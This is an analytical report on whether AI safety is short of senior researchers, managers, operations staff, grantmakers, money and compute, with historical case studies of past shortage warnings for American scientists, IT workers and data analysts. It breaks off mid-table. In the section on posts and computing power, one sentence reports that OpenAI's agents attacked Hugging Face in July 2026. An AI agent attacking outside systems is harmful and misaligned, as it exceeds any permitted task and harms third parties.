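With three juniors per senior and 10 per cent of seniors leaving each year, the field has places for about 750 juniors after five years, or more than 1,100 if no seniors leave.

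Seniors who supervise more juniors may have less time to teach each one, which the table leaves out. If seniors have five juniors each and only 6 per cent of juniors become senior each year instead of 10, growth falls back to 30 per cent. The field would gain 200 places at once but would grow no faster afterwards.

Losing juniors does less immediate harm, because others are waiting to replace them, but it reduces the number of future supervisors. Suppose a junior needs five years of supervised work to become senior, and the same number of juniors start every year. If 20 per cent of juniors leave each year, about 10 per cent become senior each year. If only 10 per cent leave, about 14 per cent become senior. By this rough estimate, halving the share of juniors who leave would speed up growth about as much as having every senior supervise a fourth junior. Both promotion rates would be lower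 in a growing field, where more of the juniors are recent recruits.

Research managers could raise capacity faster than new senior researchers. If a manager took over enough planning and personnel work for ten seniors to supervise one more junior each, the team would gain ten researchers, while an extra senior would add about four. One of the MATS researchers estimated that a manager would actually add five to ten. If he is right, and juniors are waiting, a good research manager would help a large team more than another senior would. A group of five people would gain much less because it has few seniors to relieve.

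### Operations staff and founders

The argument for senior operations staff is similar. Without them, an organisation can be unable to hire anyone else, because someone has to run recruitment, manage contracts and set up systems for a larger team. In a small organisation, a researcher often does this work badly and at the expense of research.

Separate interviews with AI safety organisations give some support to this view, but also suggest that the problem varies between employers. Someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the roles they filled in a year were close to operations. But the leader of a small, established research organisation said that operations hiring was no longer among its main problems, because it had found the right person through a personal referral. Most of the organisations hired for such roles mainly through people they already knew. An employer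 with good contacts may therefore have no trouble filling them, while another with the same budget may search for months.

The field's training and rewards both favour research. Most fellowships select for research skills, so people with other backgrounds have fewer ways to gain experience and prove their commitment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that running an AI safety organisation brings little more status or pay than technical research, whereas people in ordinary companies compete to become managers. If so, pay partly explains the lack of leaders. An organisation that believes a head of operations would let it hire five more researchers should be willing to pay that person at least as much as a researcher. If it is not, it may value the post less than it claims, or its donors may object to the salary.

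The case for more founders is weaker. The same author guesses that the number of AI safety organisations started each year is in the low tens, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. A new founder adds a great deal if she brings a good idea and attracts staff from outside the field, but if she hires senior staff from existing groups, she mostly moves research from one place to another. Founders can also be useful in existing organisations. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a non-profit founder among its recruits for operations and policy.

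Incubators may overlook some potential founders because they usually want evidence of credibility, which people in AI safety tend to earn through research. This excludes able organisers with no research record and encourages good researchers to become managers, even though they may have no particular talent for it.

### Why the field does not absorb experienced newcomers

The quickest way to get more senior people would be to recruit them from other fields. In interviews, 18 professionals trying to enter AI safety and 7 organisation leaders and recruiters described a process that often fails. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law, government and operations. Most of the jobs they discussed were in operations, management and communications, so the interviews are better evidence about those roles than about research supervisors.

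Employers had plenty of applicants. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Others reported that some candidates could not discuss the experience listed on their own CVs. One organisation found that people with strong operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials. A candidate whose background seemed less suitable did better because they set priorities well and showed independent judgement.

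Several professionals thought that employers were too cautious. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. Seven interviewees described employers as conservative, and some said that organisations openly preferred to leave a post empty than risk a bad hire. This can be sensible, since a bad manager can harm a whole team. But leaving a manager's post empty for eight months also means losing the work the team would have done with a manager, and few employers seem to account for that loss.

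Employers also had trouble judging experience from outside the field. Five people on the hiring side described questions about candidates' values that in practice tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events they had attended. Three organisations found outside credentials hard to interpret, and nine candidates did not know what employers were looking for. Some adverts combined several jobs or used titles that specialists in other fields would not recognise.

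An employer might reply that newcomers need to understand the field before making decisions in it. In the separate round of interviews with organisations, several people thought a competent senior professional could learn enough within weeks. A reader who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted this, unless the newcomer received a great deal of individual mentoring. If the reader is right, experienced newcomers would at first take up the time of the people the field is short of. Mentoring them would still be a better use of that time than mentoring most juniors if they needed help for only a few months and could then manage others.

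These interviews cannot show how common the problems are. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, which probably attracted people with bad experiences. The interviewers had direct experience of such career changes and planned to develop a solution, so they had reason to find a problem. Still, the complaints came from employers as well as applicants, and they suggest that better hiring would help without any new training. Seven of the professionals could no longer justify continuing, and five had started projects of their own. Better hiring might have kept some of them in the field.

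### Grantmakers and money

If 45 grantmakers (the middle of the estimated range of 30 to 60) distributed an illustrative $300 million a year, each would handle about $6.7 million. That is enough to employ 13 people at a cost of $500,000 each. One more grantmaker would probably add less than this average, because existing staff should already have funded the best proposals they saw.

Some good proposals may never get a proper reading, though. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, who thinks that funders often miss promising opportunities because they lack staff. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving likewise writes that if people wish it were doing something it isn't, a likely reason is that it hasn't had time to think about it. Both know the work well, but busy grantmakers see the unread proposals and may have less idea how many are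 worth funding.

Funders have also expanded. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 to 10 grantmakers in a year, and Coefficient Giving tripled its technical AI safety team in the same time. This suggests that a shortage of grantmakers need not last as long as a shortage of senior researchers, especially if junior people can do the job. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* speculates that the teams might lose quality if they grew any faster, but no funder has said so.

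The number of independent funders also matters. Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, but constraints on its public position keep it from funding some broad categories of projects. Whether such a project exists could depend on a small grant from another funder, however much money Coefficient Giving has.

The case that money is short is strongest for particular people and projects. The small technical groups in MATS's 2024 interviews were short of money. Many newcomers do unpaid or badly paid work before they find a job, which favours people with savings. Three experienced professionals could afford to do this but knew others who could not.

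More money may be on the way. In spring 2026, a prediction market gave an 84 per cent chance that Anthropic would sell shares to the public before April 2027. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* predicted that such a sale would bring in far more money than the field could manage well. The sale has since taken place, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The amount that reaches AI safety depends on how much shareholders and staff give away, and to whom. If they give a lot to the field, grantmakers will become scarcer relative to money.

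Money can also buy some of the other inputs. A non-profit could offer a senior company engineer enough to make up for lost shares, or pay an experienced manager to spend six months learning the field. A shortage of senior staff is therefore partly a shortage of money, at least for employers who could raise pay without upsetting their donors. Funders could help show whether money or grantmakers are in short supply by publishing how many good proposals they could not afford and how many proposals they had no time to assess.

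### Posts, computing power and access

At a large company, managers partly determine the number of safety researchers by approving posts and assigning work to existing staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026. The company hired people and moved some existing researchers to this work, and growth accelerated after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The figure may overstate the increase, because OpenAI wants to appear serious about safety and staff may have recorded such work more carefully after the attack. But if it is even roughly accurate, the company had many people who could do safety work and had assigned them to other projects.

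OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of the team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff. Researchers therefore presumably value 30 per cent of their computing power about as much as 40 per cent of their staff, which makes one per cent of the computing power worth slightly more than one per cent of the staff. This is one of the few direct attempts to measure what different inputs are worth to researchers, but the answers were hypothetical and came from research teams in general, not only safety teams. OpenAI also sells these agents, so it benefits when they are valued highly.

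AI agents are expensive for organisations that have to buy them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at the company's list prices, which would be about $600,000 over 250 working days. That is more than the highest salary METR advertised in June. A non-profit whose staff used agents as heavily could spend more on computing than on payroll, and money could again become its main constraint even if it had enough people.

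Outside evaluators need access that neither money nor staff can provide. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that this access depends on company policy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Another researcher might have improved the analysis but could not have made that evidence public.

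Apollo Research faces a similar limit at OpenAI. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers can know that information is missing but not what it is.

### Does automated research reduce the need for people?

AI systems are doing more of the work that junior researchers used to do. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, and agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one.

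METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial of how much a better model helps a human researcher. METR gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The trial was a pilot with a single task, which suited AI because success could be measured by timing the program.

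Making researchers almost twice as fast does not necessarily halve the number needed. METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). The staff probably exaggerated, and many of the gains were too recent to have had their full effect on the scores. But both figures could be accurate if AI helps with only some of the work. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. The unchanged part would then take up nine-tenths of the researchers' time, and people who were good at it would become more valuable.

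For AI safety, the unchanged part probably includes deciding what to study and judging whether a result means anything. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of such abilities, including a task to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful, Newsroom America reports. This is strong evidence that AI could not yet replace METR's senior researchers, since inventing evaluations is a large part of their job. That may soon change, because METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, although a design can evidently meet a minimum standard without being worth using.

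Some evaluation work also inherently requires people. METR has to pay skilled humans to do a task in order to measure how long it takes them. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, estimated that an incomplete set of these measurements had taken several researcher-years. As models become able to do longer tasks, each new measurement takes longer.

Forecasts of how soon AI will take over more of this work vary widely. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. He points out that from June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. His point is about the rate of progress, though, and the agents did improve over those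 months.

In the 2025 MATS interviews, employers expected demand to shift from junior to senior people, which fits the evidence on judgement. In the short run, AI could ease the shortage of supervisors. A senior researcher who used agents to run her experiments would need fewer juniors, although checking the agents' work would take some of the time she saved.

In the long run it could worsen the shortage of seniors, because juniors become seniors by working in the field. If each of the 100 seniors in the supervision model took on one junior instead of three, and 10 per cent of juniors still became senior each year, there would be ten new seniors a year instead of 30. If 10 per cent of the seniors also left each year, their number would not grow. Employers could avoid this by hiring more juniors than their current experiments require, but each would be paying to train people who might later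 work for someone else.

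## Were the warnings of shortages of scientists and IT workers borne out?

Most claims about a shortage of AI safety staff are too recent to check, but three earlier American warnings are old enough to judge. In the late 1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, forecast a shortfall of about 675,000 scientists and engineers, which never appeared. In 1998 a trade association estimated that companies had 346,000 unfilled IT posts. Companies were struggling to hire, but the IT boom ended within a few years. In the 2000s business and university leaders warned that the United States had too few scientists and engineers. That was true of some specialities but not of science and engineering as a whole.

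### The science foundation's missing graduates

The NSF's policy analysts began their work in 1984 at the request of the White House science office. Wells (1992) described the history of this work to Congress in *NSF Review*, on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes. In April 1987 the analysts published *The Science and Engineering Pipeline*, which projected a cumulative shortfall of 692,000 bachelor's degrees in natural science and engineering between 1985 and 2010. The better-known figure, 675,000 by 2006, comes from later drafts.

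Erich Bloch, the NSF's director, explained the demographic method to a Senate committee in 1986, a year before the study came out. He said the number of 22-year-olds was falling, so even if the same share of them took science and engineering degrees as in 1983, the country would produce nearly 700,000 fewer graduates over the next 20 years. His notes appear in *Supplement to Projecting Science and Engineering Personnel Requirements for the 1990s*, a guide to the record of a later hearing, written by Marr, a fierce critic of the NSF.

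A made-up example shows how small yearly differences add up to such a total. Suppose a country has 4 million 22-year-olds and 5 per cent of them earn a science degree, which makes 200,000 graduates a year. If the number of 22-year-olds drops to 3.5 million and the share stays the same, the country produces 175,000 graduates a year, which is 25,000 fewer each year and 625,000 fewer over 25 years. The shortfall would disappear if the share rose to about 5.7 per cent.

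As Wells explained, the NSF used "shortfall" to mean the gap between a past or expected number and the actual or adjusted one. The analysts compared future graduates with past graduates, not with jobs, so they could have found a large shortfall even if thousands of engineers were out of work. Some NSF staff saw the problem early. A commenter on a 1985 draft about doctorates, apparently Charles Dickens of the agency's statistics division, pointed out that a shortage depends on demand as well as supply.

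Many people outside the NSF took the shortfall for a shortage of workers. The introduction to Atkinson's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists* said that demand would exceed supply by almost 400,000 in 2000. Marr reproduces the American Association of Engineering Societies' account of how another version of the number changed as it passed from NSF drafts to a federal task force, the Chronicle of Higher Education, a coalition of women's colleges and finally a local newspaper in Maryland.

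| Who made the claim | Number missing | By when |
|---|---|---|
| NSF working drafts, late 1980s | 540,000 graduates | 2000 |
| Federal task force, 1988 | Up to 560,000 professionals | 2010 |
| Chronicle of Higher Education, 1989 | 560,000 scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| Women's College Coalition, 1989 | About 750,000 scientists and engineers | 2000 |
| Frederick Post, 1990 | 750,000 scientists and engineers | 2000 |

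The figure for 2000 had grown by 39 per cent in about two years without any new research, and only the newspaper used the word "shortage".

The NSF stood to gain from the forecast. Mervis reports in *Bloch Fleshes Out Long-term NSF Budget* that the administration wanted to double the agency's budget to $3.2 billion by 1992. In his 1986 statement, Bloch said that too few young people were going into science and blamed this on underfunding of basic research. The forecast shortfall supported his case for more money. This motive does not prove that the analysts distorted their numbers, since the fall in the number of young people was real, but it gave the agency little reason to correct people who misunderstood the forecast.

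The study also had less outside review than the NSF claimed. In 1991 the NSF gave Congress the names of nine reviewers, seven from outside the agency. When the GAO contacted all nine, eight said they had given no formal comments, and the ninth could not remember. NSF officials explained that by "review" they had meant "professional interaction". The study did pass the agency's internal checks, though the head of public affairs told the GAO that he would not approve it as an NSF report. It came out with a disclaimer that it was not official policy.

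Some of the best-informed critics worked for the NSF itself. Marr (2010), in *Table of Contents*, lists critical reviews that Joel Barries and Mary Golladay of the statistics division wrote of a 1989 draft. Peter House, who ran the policy analysis division, rejected their criticism. All three worked for the NSF, but only House's reputation depended on the forecast.

Congress began to investigate the NSF's forecast in 1991. Mervis, in *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*, reported that a House panel wanted to know whether politics had influenced it. Howard Wolpe, the congressman in charge, also asked whether the forecast had received enough review, though he told The Scientist that its figure of 675,000 might be accurate. A badly reviewed forecast can still be right, so the inquiry's findings about procedure could not settle whether the country lacked scientists.

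The job market gave clearer evidence. *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed* (West, 1994) reports that experts told Congress the shortage had "never materialized" and that many fields had a surplus. Young physicists had a particularly hard time. In surveys by the American Institute of Physics, the share of new PhDs with potentially permanent jobs fell from 30 per cent in 1991 to 20 per cent in 1993, and their unemployment rate rose from 1 per cent in 1989 to 6 per cent in 1993.

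The forecast is unlikely to have prevented the shortage by drawing students into science. The NSF expected the shortage to begin in the late 1980s, and few students who chose a science degree because of the 1987 study would have graduated before 1991.

### IT vacancies in the dot-com boom

The Information Technology Association of America (ITAA) represented technology companies, which stood to gain from a larger supply of programmers. In February 1997 it estimated that American companies had 190,000 unfilled IT jobs. The Department of Commerce then cited this estimate in a report subtitled *The Shortage of Information Technology Workers*, prepared for a conference it organised with the ITAA, the Department of Education and the University of California at Berkeley. In early 1998 the ITAA raised its estimate to 346,000 in a second study, with Virginia Polytechnic Institute.

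Two members of Congress asked the GAO to check Commerce's evidence. The GAO's *Information Technology* (1998) found that the ITAA had sent its first survey to 2,000 companies and received 271 replies, a response rate of 14 per cent. The second survey produced 532 interviews from 1,493 calls, or 36 per cent. The GAO considered 75 per cent the usual minimum for a sound national estimate.

A low response rate matters because companies with hiring problems have more reason to reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of the 2,000 companies have serious trouble hiring. If 80 of them reply, along with 191 of the others, 30 per cent of the replies report trouble, although the true figure is 10 per cent. If 1,500 companies had replied, the figure would have been at most 13 per cent, even if all 200 with trouble were among them.

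According to SSTI's *But Agree More Info, Data Needed on IT Labor*, Commerce called the GAO's standard "unrealistic". It may have been, since companies can ignore a voluntary survey, but that does not make 271 replies any more reliable. The ITAA had also given too little information on how long posts had been vacant, whether the pay was high enough to attract qualified people, and whether companies counted jobs that contractors were already doing.

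Commerce's comparison of supply and demand was weaker still. It set 95,000 new IT jobs a year against the 24,553 students who had earned bachelor's degrees in computing in 1994. But only about a quarter of people in computing jobs in 1993 had a computing degree. If employers kept hiring in that proportion, 95,000 jobs would need about 24,000 computing graduates, almost exactly the number available. Commerce also stressed that computing degrees had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 1986, but did not take into account that 1986 was the peak year.

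The GAO found that weekly earnings in computer occupations had grown no faster between 1983 and 1997 than those of professionals in general. Commerce replied that its report had never concluded that a shortage existed, despite the title. The GAO warned that Commerce's failure to demonstrate a shortage did not mean there was none.

That caution was wise, because pay growth was already speeding up. The National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001) found that from 1996 to 1999 real wages rose by 3.8 per cent a year for programmers and 4.5 per cent for systems analysts, compared with 3.2 per cent for professionals in general. The GAO's 14-year average hid most of this change. Arrow and Capron's theory predicts that pay will lag behind a rise in demand.

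Base wages also left out share options. In a private survey of technology companies, total pay for software staff grew by 7.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 1999, while base salaries grew by 5.1 per cent. For software managers the figures were 25 and 6.8 per cent. The Council inferred from this that managers were much scarcer than technical staff, though the share-price bubble probably explains some of the difference.

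The National Research Council believed employers who said that they had trouble hiring, but preferred to call the labour market "tight". It showed that many vacancies can arise even when there are enough qualified workers. Its formula for the share of posts that are vacant is:

*vacancy rate* = (*turnover* + *growth*) × *time to fill a post*

In Silicon Valley about 28 per cent of staff left their jobs each year, and a post took 3.7 months to fill. The Council added a national estimate that employment in the main IT occupations was growing by about 8 per cent a year, which brings the posts to be filled each year to 36 per cent of staff. Multiplying this by 3.7/12 gives a vacancy rate of 11 per cent. For companies in other industries that employed IT staff, the Council assumed turnover of 20 per cent and two months to fill a post, which gives about 5 per cent with the same growth rate. It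 put the combined vacancy rate at 6 to 7 per cent.

The ITAA's second study, *Help Wanted*, fits this picture better than its title might suggest. An appendix published by the National Academies shows that the association counted 3.35 million core IT positions, so 346,000 vacancies would be about 10 per cent. At a rate of 6.5 per cent, 218,000 positions would have been vacant simply because people changed jobs, companies grew and hiring took time. That rate is higher than normal for quiet years, because turnover and hiring times both rise in a boom. But many of these vacancies appeared because an IT worker had left to fill a vacancy at another company.

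The association's total was probably too high as well. An official survey found only 2.36 million people employed in a similar group of occupations in 1998. If the ITAA overestimated vacancies by roughly the same proportion as the workforce, the true number was nearer 250,000, which would still have been a lot.

Some of the reported shortages had little to do with the number of programmers in the country. The Department of Defense had a vacancy rate of 10 to 12 per cent in its IT workforce of about 60,000. It paid new computer science graduates about $32,000, while the average starting salary was about $45,000. Training more programmers would have helped the department only if some of them were willing to accept much less than the market rate.

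The Council finished its work in 2000, in the tenth year of an economic expansion. It wrote that nobody could tell when a downturn would come, and one came almost immediately. Hal Salzman, a professor of public policy at Rutgers University, writes in *What Shortages?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2013) that IT wages fell when the bubble burst, followed by the number of computer science graduates. In 2013 wages were still at about their late-1990s level. A student who began a four-year degree in 1998, when the ITAA announced its 346,000 vacancies, would have graduated in 2002, after the boom had ended.

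Forecasters with no stake in the industry also failed to foresee the bust. Hira's article in Issues in Science and Technology shows that the Bureau of Labor Statistics overestimated growth in computer and mathematical jobs more than threefold for 2000 to 2010, then underestimated it more than twofold for the next decade. Both times it had projected recent trends forward, first from a bubble and then from a slow recovery. The ITAA's critics were right about its methods, but more careful methods would not have predicted the crash.

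### Engineers, offshoring and visas

After the crash, many companies moved IT work to countries with lower wages, and the public objected. In 2004 legislators in 40 states introduced more than 200 bills to restrict the practice, up from four states the year before. Companies had justified the moves by their lower costs, but Salzman argues that they then began to say America had too few trained workers. He does not prove their motive, but the new argument was more useful to them politically because it supported both offshoring and more visas for foreign staff.

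The most influential warning was *Rising Above the Gathering Storm*, which the National Academies published in 2005. It called for more investment in research, better science and mathematics teaching in schools, and more trained scientists and engineers. Five years later Norm Augustine, who chaired its committee, compared the position of the United States to a Category 5 hurricane. The report was about national competitiveness as much as hiring. Much of its argument was about what the country needed but did not have, and a lack of job vacancies could not refute that.

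Researchers who looked for a shortage in the labour market mostly did not find one. In 2004 RAND examined whether the scientific workforce would meet the federal government's needs, and found little evidence of a general shortage. Salzman and Lindsay Lowell reached a similar conclusion in a 2007 study for the Urban Institute. RAND does much of its work for government bodies that employ scientists, so it had no obvious reason to play down a shortage.

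In 2013 Salzman compared the 500,000 students who graduated each year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) with about 180,000 openings. Even allowing for graduates who could use their skills in related occupations, he put supply 50 to 70 per cent above demand. IT, the industry that complained most about shortages, hired only two-thirds of each year's new computer science graduates.

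Salzman also checked Steve Jobs's 2011 claim to President Obama that Apple would have placed 700,000 manufacturing jobs in the United States if it could have found enough engineers. An electronics worker cost about $42,000 a year in America and $4,800 at Apple's contractor in China. The difference for 700,000 workers is $26 billion a year, slightly more than Apple's profit in 2011. Apple needed 8,700 industrial engineers for these operations, and could surely have attracted them from other employers for far less than $26 billion a year. Wages for production workers explain its decision much better than a shortage of engineers does.

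Oil companies needed more petroleum engineers because they were expanding exploration while many of their engineers approached retirement. They raised starting pay by 40 per cent over five years, and the number of petroleum engineering graduates more than doubled. IT companies complained of a shortage too, but pay in their industry stayed flat.

Later wage data from Hira are also strong evidence against a general shortage, though like the wage data of the 1990s they may leave out share options. Between 2016 and 2021 real wages in computer and mathematical occupations fell by 0.4 per cent, while those of accountants rose by 1.2 per cent and those of lawyers by 3.3 per cent. Real wages also fell for software developers and for every type of engineer. Medical scientists and chemists were among the few whose pay rose faster than that of professionals and managers in general.

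### What the sceptics' figures leave out

Salzman's account of visas complicates his evidence on pay. He estimates that the government let in enough foreign guest workers to fill as many as two-thirds of new IT jobs, and argues that they kept wages down. If so, wages would have risen faster without them, and an employer could say that the visas prevented a shortage. Salzman could answer that higher pay would have drawn more Americans into the industry, as it did in petroleum engineering. They disagree less about the facts than about whether a country should fill such jobs through higher wages or immigration.

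A graduate who takes a job in another field does not always indicate a surplus, either. Salzman and his colleagues found that 32 per cent of computer science graduates who were not working in IT said they could not find an IT job. The other two-thirds had different reasons. Lowell found that students who began with an interest in STEM but chose other careers went into better-paid fields, which suggests that IT and engineering were not paying enough to attract everyone qualified for them.

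The two sides also counted job openings differently. Jonathan Rothwell of the Brookings Institution used online adverts to estimate that in 2010 there were seven openings in computer occupations for every graduate with a relevant degree. Hira compared degrees with projected job growth and found more degrees than new jobs. American universities awarded 97,047 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2020, while he expected growth to create 56,900 computing and mathematics jobs a year for people with degrees. In engineering, the 148,120 degrees awarded in one year exceeded the job growth projected for the decade.

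A hypothetical occupation with 1,000 workers shows how both methods can mislead. Suppose that each year it gains 20 new jobs, 30 workers retire or leave for other work, 200 change employers, and universities produce 60 graduates who want to enter it.

| What the analyst counts | Openings a year | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|
| Net growth in jobs | 20 | Three graduates for every opening |
| Posts that employers advertise | 250 | More than four openings for every graduate |
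| Posts that need someone new to the occupation | 50 | Six graduates for every five openings |

The last count is the right one for deciding how many people to train. Hira acknowledges that employers must replace people who retire or change careers, but his comparison leaves out these replacements. In a slow-growing field such as engineering, replacements can easily outnumber new jobs, so his figures exaggerate the surplus. Rothwell's figure, by contrast, overstates the need for new workers, because when someone moves between companies, the old employer may advertise the job even though the occupation has lost no one.

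The sceptics also had interests and backers of their own. Salzman, Lowell and Daniel Kuehn published a 2013 study of guest workers with the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by trade unions. The 2 per cent unemployment benchmark that Hira used against Microsoft comes from the same institute. Unions want to protect their members' pay, which more foreign workers might reduce. Some engineering societies called the IT shortage of the 1990s exaggerated, but they represent people who benefit when engineers are scarce. The wage figures are stronger evidence than either side's count of openings because they come mostly from official surveys, although each side can still choose which years and occupations to compare.

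### Shortages in a surplus

Employers could be right that one speciality was short of workers even if, as the sceptics said, there was no shortage overall. In the early 2010s a typical American engineering professor trained almost seven PhD students over a career but would leave only one post for them. In 2011 only 38 per cent of new chemistry PhDs had a full-time job other than a temporary research post, down from 51 per cent in 2008. Software developers were doing much better, with unemployment falling from 4 per cent in 2011 to 2.2 per cent in early 2013.

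Even a single occupation could have unemployment and a shortage at the same time. Unemployment among electrical engineers reached 6.5 per cent in early 2013, yet research institutes that worked for the government said they could not find enough engineers with doctorates. Much of their work was open only to American citizens. Private companies recruiting at the same time did not report this problem, so citizenship rules were probably the main cause.

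Department of Defense representatives told a National Academy of Sciences committee almost unanimously that they faced no general crisis. But the department had 800 funded posts for systems engineers and other specialists that had been open for 90 days or more. These vacancies are much closer to a shortage in the strict sense than anything in the NSF's forecast, because the department had the money and could identify the jobs it could not fill. They don't show whether higher pay would have filled those jobs.

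Some of these shortages involved very few people. One government contractor wanted only about a dozen people with doctorates in each of several fields, such as nuclear engineering, but few American citizens had the right degree. A gap that small could not be seen in a national count of graduates. AI safety is small enough that the same could be true there, so a large supply of computer science graduates is weak evidence that the field can find research supervisors.

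### Five cycles of alarm

In *Falling Behind?* (2014), the demographer Michael Teitelbaum, a former vice-president of the Sloan Foundation, identified five alarms about the supply of scientists and engineers since the Second World War, three during the Cold War and two after it. He argued that the government started most of the early ones out of fear of the Soviet Union, while technology companies, universities that wanted research money and campaigners for immigration drove the later ones. *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?* (Ivanchev, 2019) summarises his argument.

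Each alarm led to a boom and then a bust, over a cycle of 10 to 20 years. Politicians responded with more research funding or more visas, and the number of scientists and engineers grew. The growth proved unsustainable, and the people who had entered the field had trouble finding work. Students then avoided science, which contributed to the next alarm. On this account, a false alarm can do lasting harm because people spend years training for jobs that are gone by the time they are ready.

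Five cases are too few to establish a general law. Teitelbaum also chose episodes in which people had raised an alarm, so his history cannot show how often a real shortage develops without one. Ivanchev notes that the book contains little quantitative analysis. Some busts also had causes other than an alarm. The collapse of the dot-com bubble would have put programmers out of work even if the ITAA had never published a survey.

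Teitelbaum recommends raising research funding and visa numbers gradually, and asking politically independent agencies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics to assess the need for staff. If a shortage is real, gradual growth makes employers wait longer for people. Ivanchev, who works for the Bureau, repeats the advice to rely on its assessments but doesn't mention how far off its projections for computer jobs had been.

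## What came of later warnings in data science, cybersecurity, chips and AI?

Since 2011, consultants, trade groups and professional bodies have warned of shortages of data analysts, cybersecurity staff, chip workers and AI specialists. Data science grew quickly, but pay in the field has lately risen only a little faster than in other jobs. The main publisher of cybersecurity shortage estimates stopped publishing its headline figure in 2025. A trade association expected employment in American chip-making to grow after 2023. It fell instead, though companies still have trouble finding experienced engineers. The forecasts about AI workers run to 2027 and beyond, so it is too early to judge them.

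### Data analysts

In May 2011 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, forecast that by 2018 the United States could lack 140,000 to 190,000 people with "deep analytical skills". It also expected a shortage of 1.5 million managers and analysts who could use data to make decisions. McKinsey advises companies on such matters, so it stood to gain if they took the warning seriously.

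According to TIBCO's *Critical Shortage Of "Data Geek" Talent Predicted By 2018*, McKinsey modelled employment from 2008 to 2018 and projected a gap of 50 to 60 per cent between supply and demand. If these percentages are shares of supply, McKinsey expected about 300,000 qualified people in 2018, almost twice the 156,000 it counted in 2008. It predicted a shortage because it expected demand to triple.

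Others repeated the forecast with less caution. McKinsey had written that the country "could face" a shortage. SAS's *The growing shortage of analytical talent and where to find it* (2012) quoted that sentence accurately but called a growing shortage in most of the world's economies "clear". TIBCO wrote that there would be 140,000 to 190,000 unfilled positions. Both companies sell software to analysts. Analytics magazine (2011), which had less commercial interest in a shortage, described McKinsey's model as a survey that documented a shortfall.

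Two years before the forecast was due to come true, McKinsey issued another, saying the country could be short of up to 250,000 data scientists by 2024 (Education Week, 2016). Business leaders had told McKinsey that analysts were far harder to find and keep than other staff.

It is hard to say whether the shortage arrived in 2018, because official statistics did not yet list data scientists separately. In August of that year, LinkedIn reported a national shortage of about 151,000 people with data-science skills, which is within McKinsey's range. But LinkedIn sells recruitment services, and it may not have counted the same kind of people as McKinsey.

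Later official figures suggest that supply responded well. According to the federal Occupational Outlook Handbook, the number of data scientists rose from 113,300 in 2021 to 245,900 in 2024, though some may only have changed job titles. Their median pay rose by 12 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for all workers, and neither rise kept up with inflation. An occupation does not have a severe shortage if it doubles in size while its relative pay rises so little. Universities had opened many master's courses in data science, and people with degrees in statistics, physics or economics could move into the field without starting again.

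### The cybersecurity "workforce gap"

For years the best-known number in cybersecurity was the worldwide workforce gap published by ISC2, a professional body that sells certificates to security staff. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) left the number out, for the first time according to MeriTalk.

The 2024 gap was 4,763,963 people, up 19.1 per cent from 2023, according to Government Technology. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* puts the existing workforce at 5.5 million. By these figures, the world needed 87 per cent more security staff than it had.

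ISC2's gap measures unmet need rather than funded vacancies. ISC2 defined it as the number of professionals that respondents said their organisations needed to be properly secure, minus the number already at work. It combined their answers with an estimate of the whole workforce and other data.

The gap can be much larger than the number of open posts. Suppose that 100 organisations employ 1,000 security staff and their managers say they need 1,600, a gap of 600. The organisations have money for only 90 more people, and have spent more than six months trying to fill 30 of those 90 posts at a competitive salary. In a downturn, they then lay off 50 people and cancel 50 vacancies, including 20 of the 30 that had been open for more than six months.

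| Measure | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
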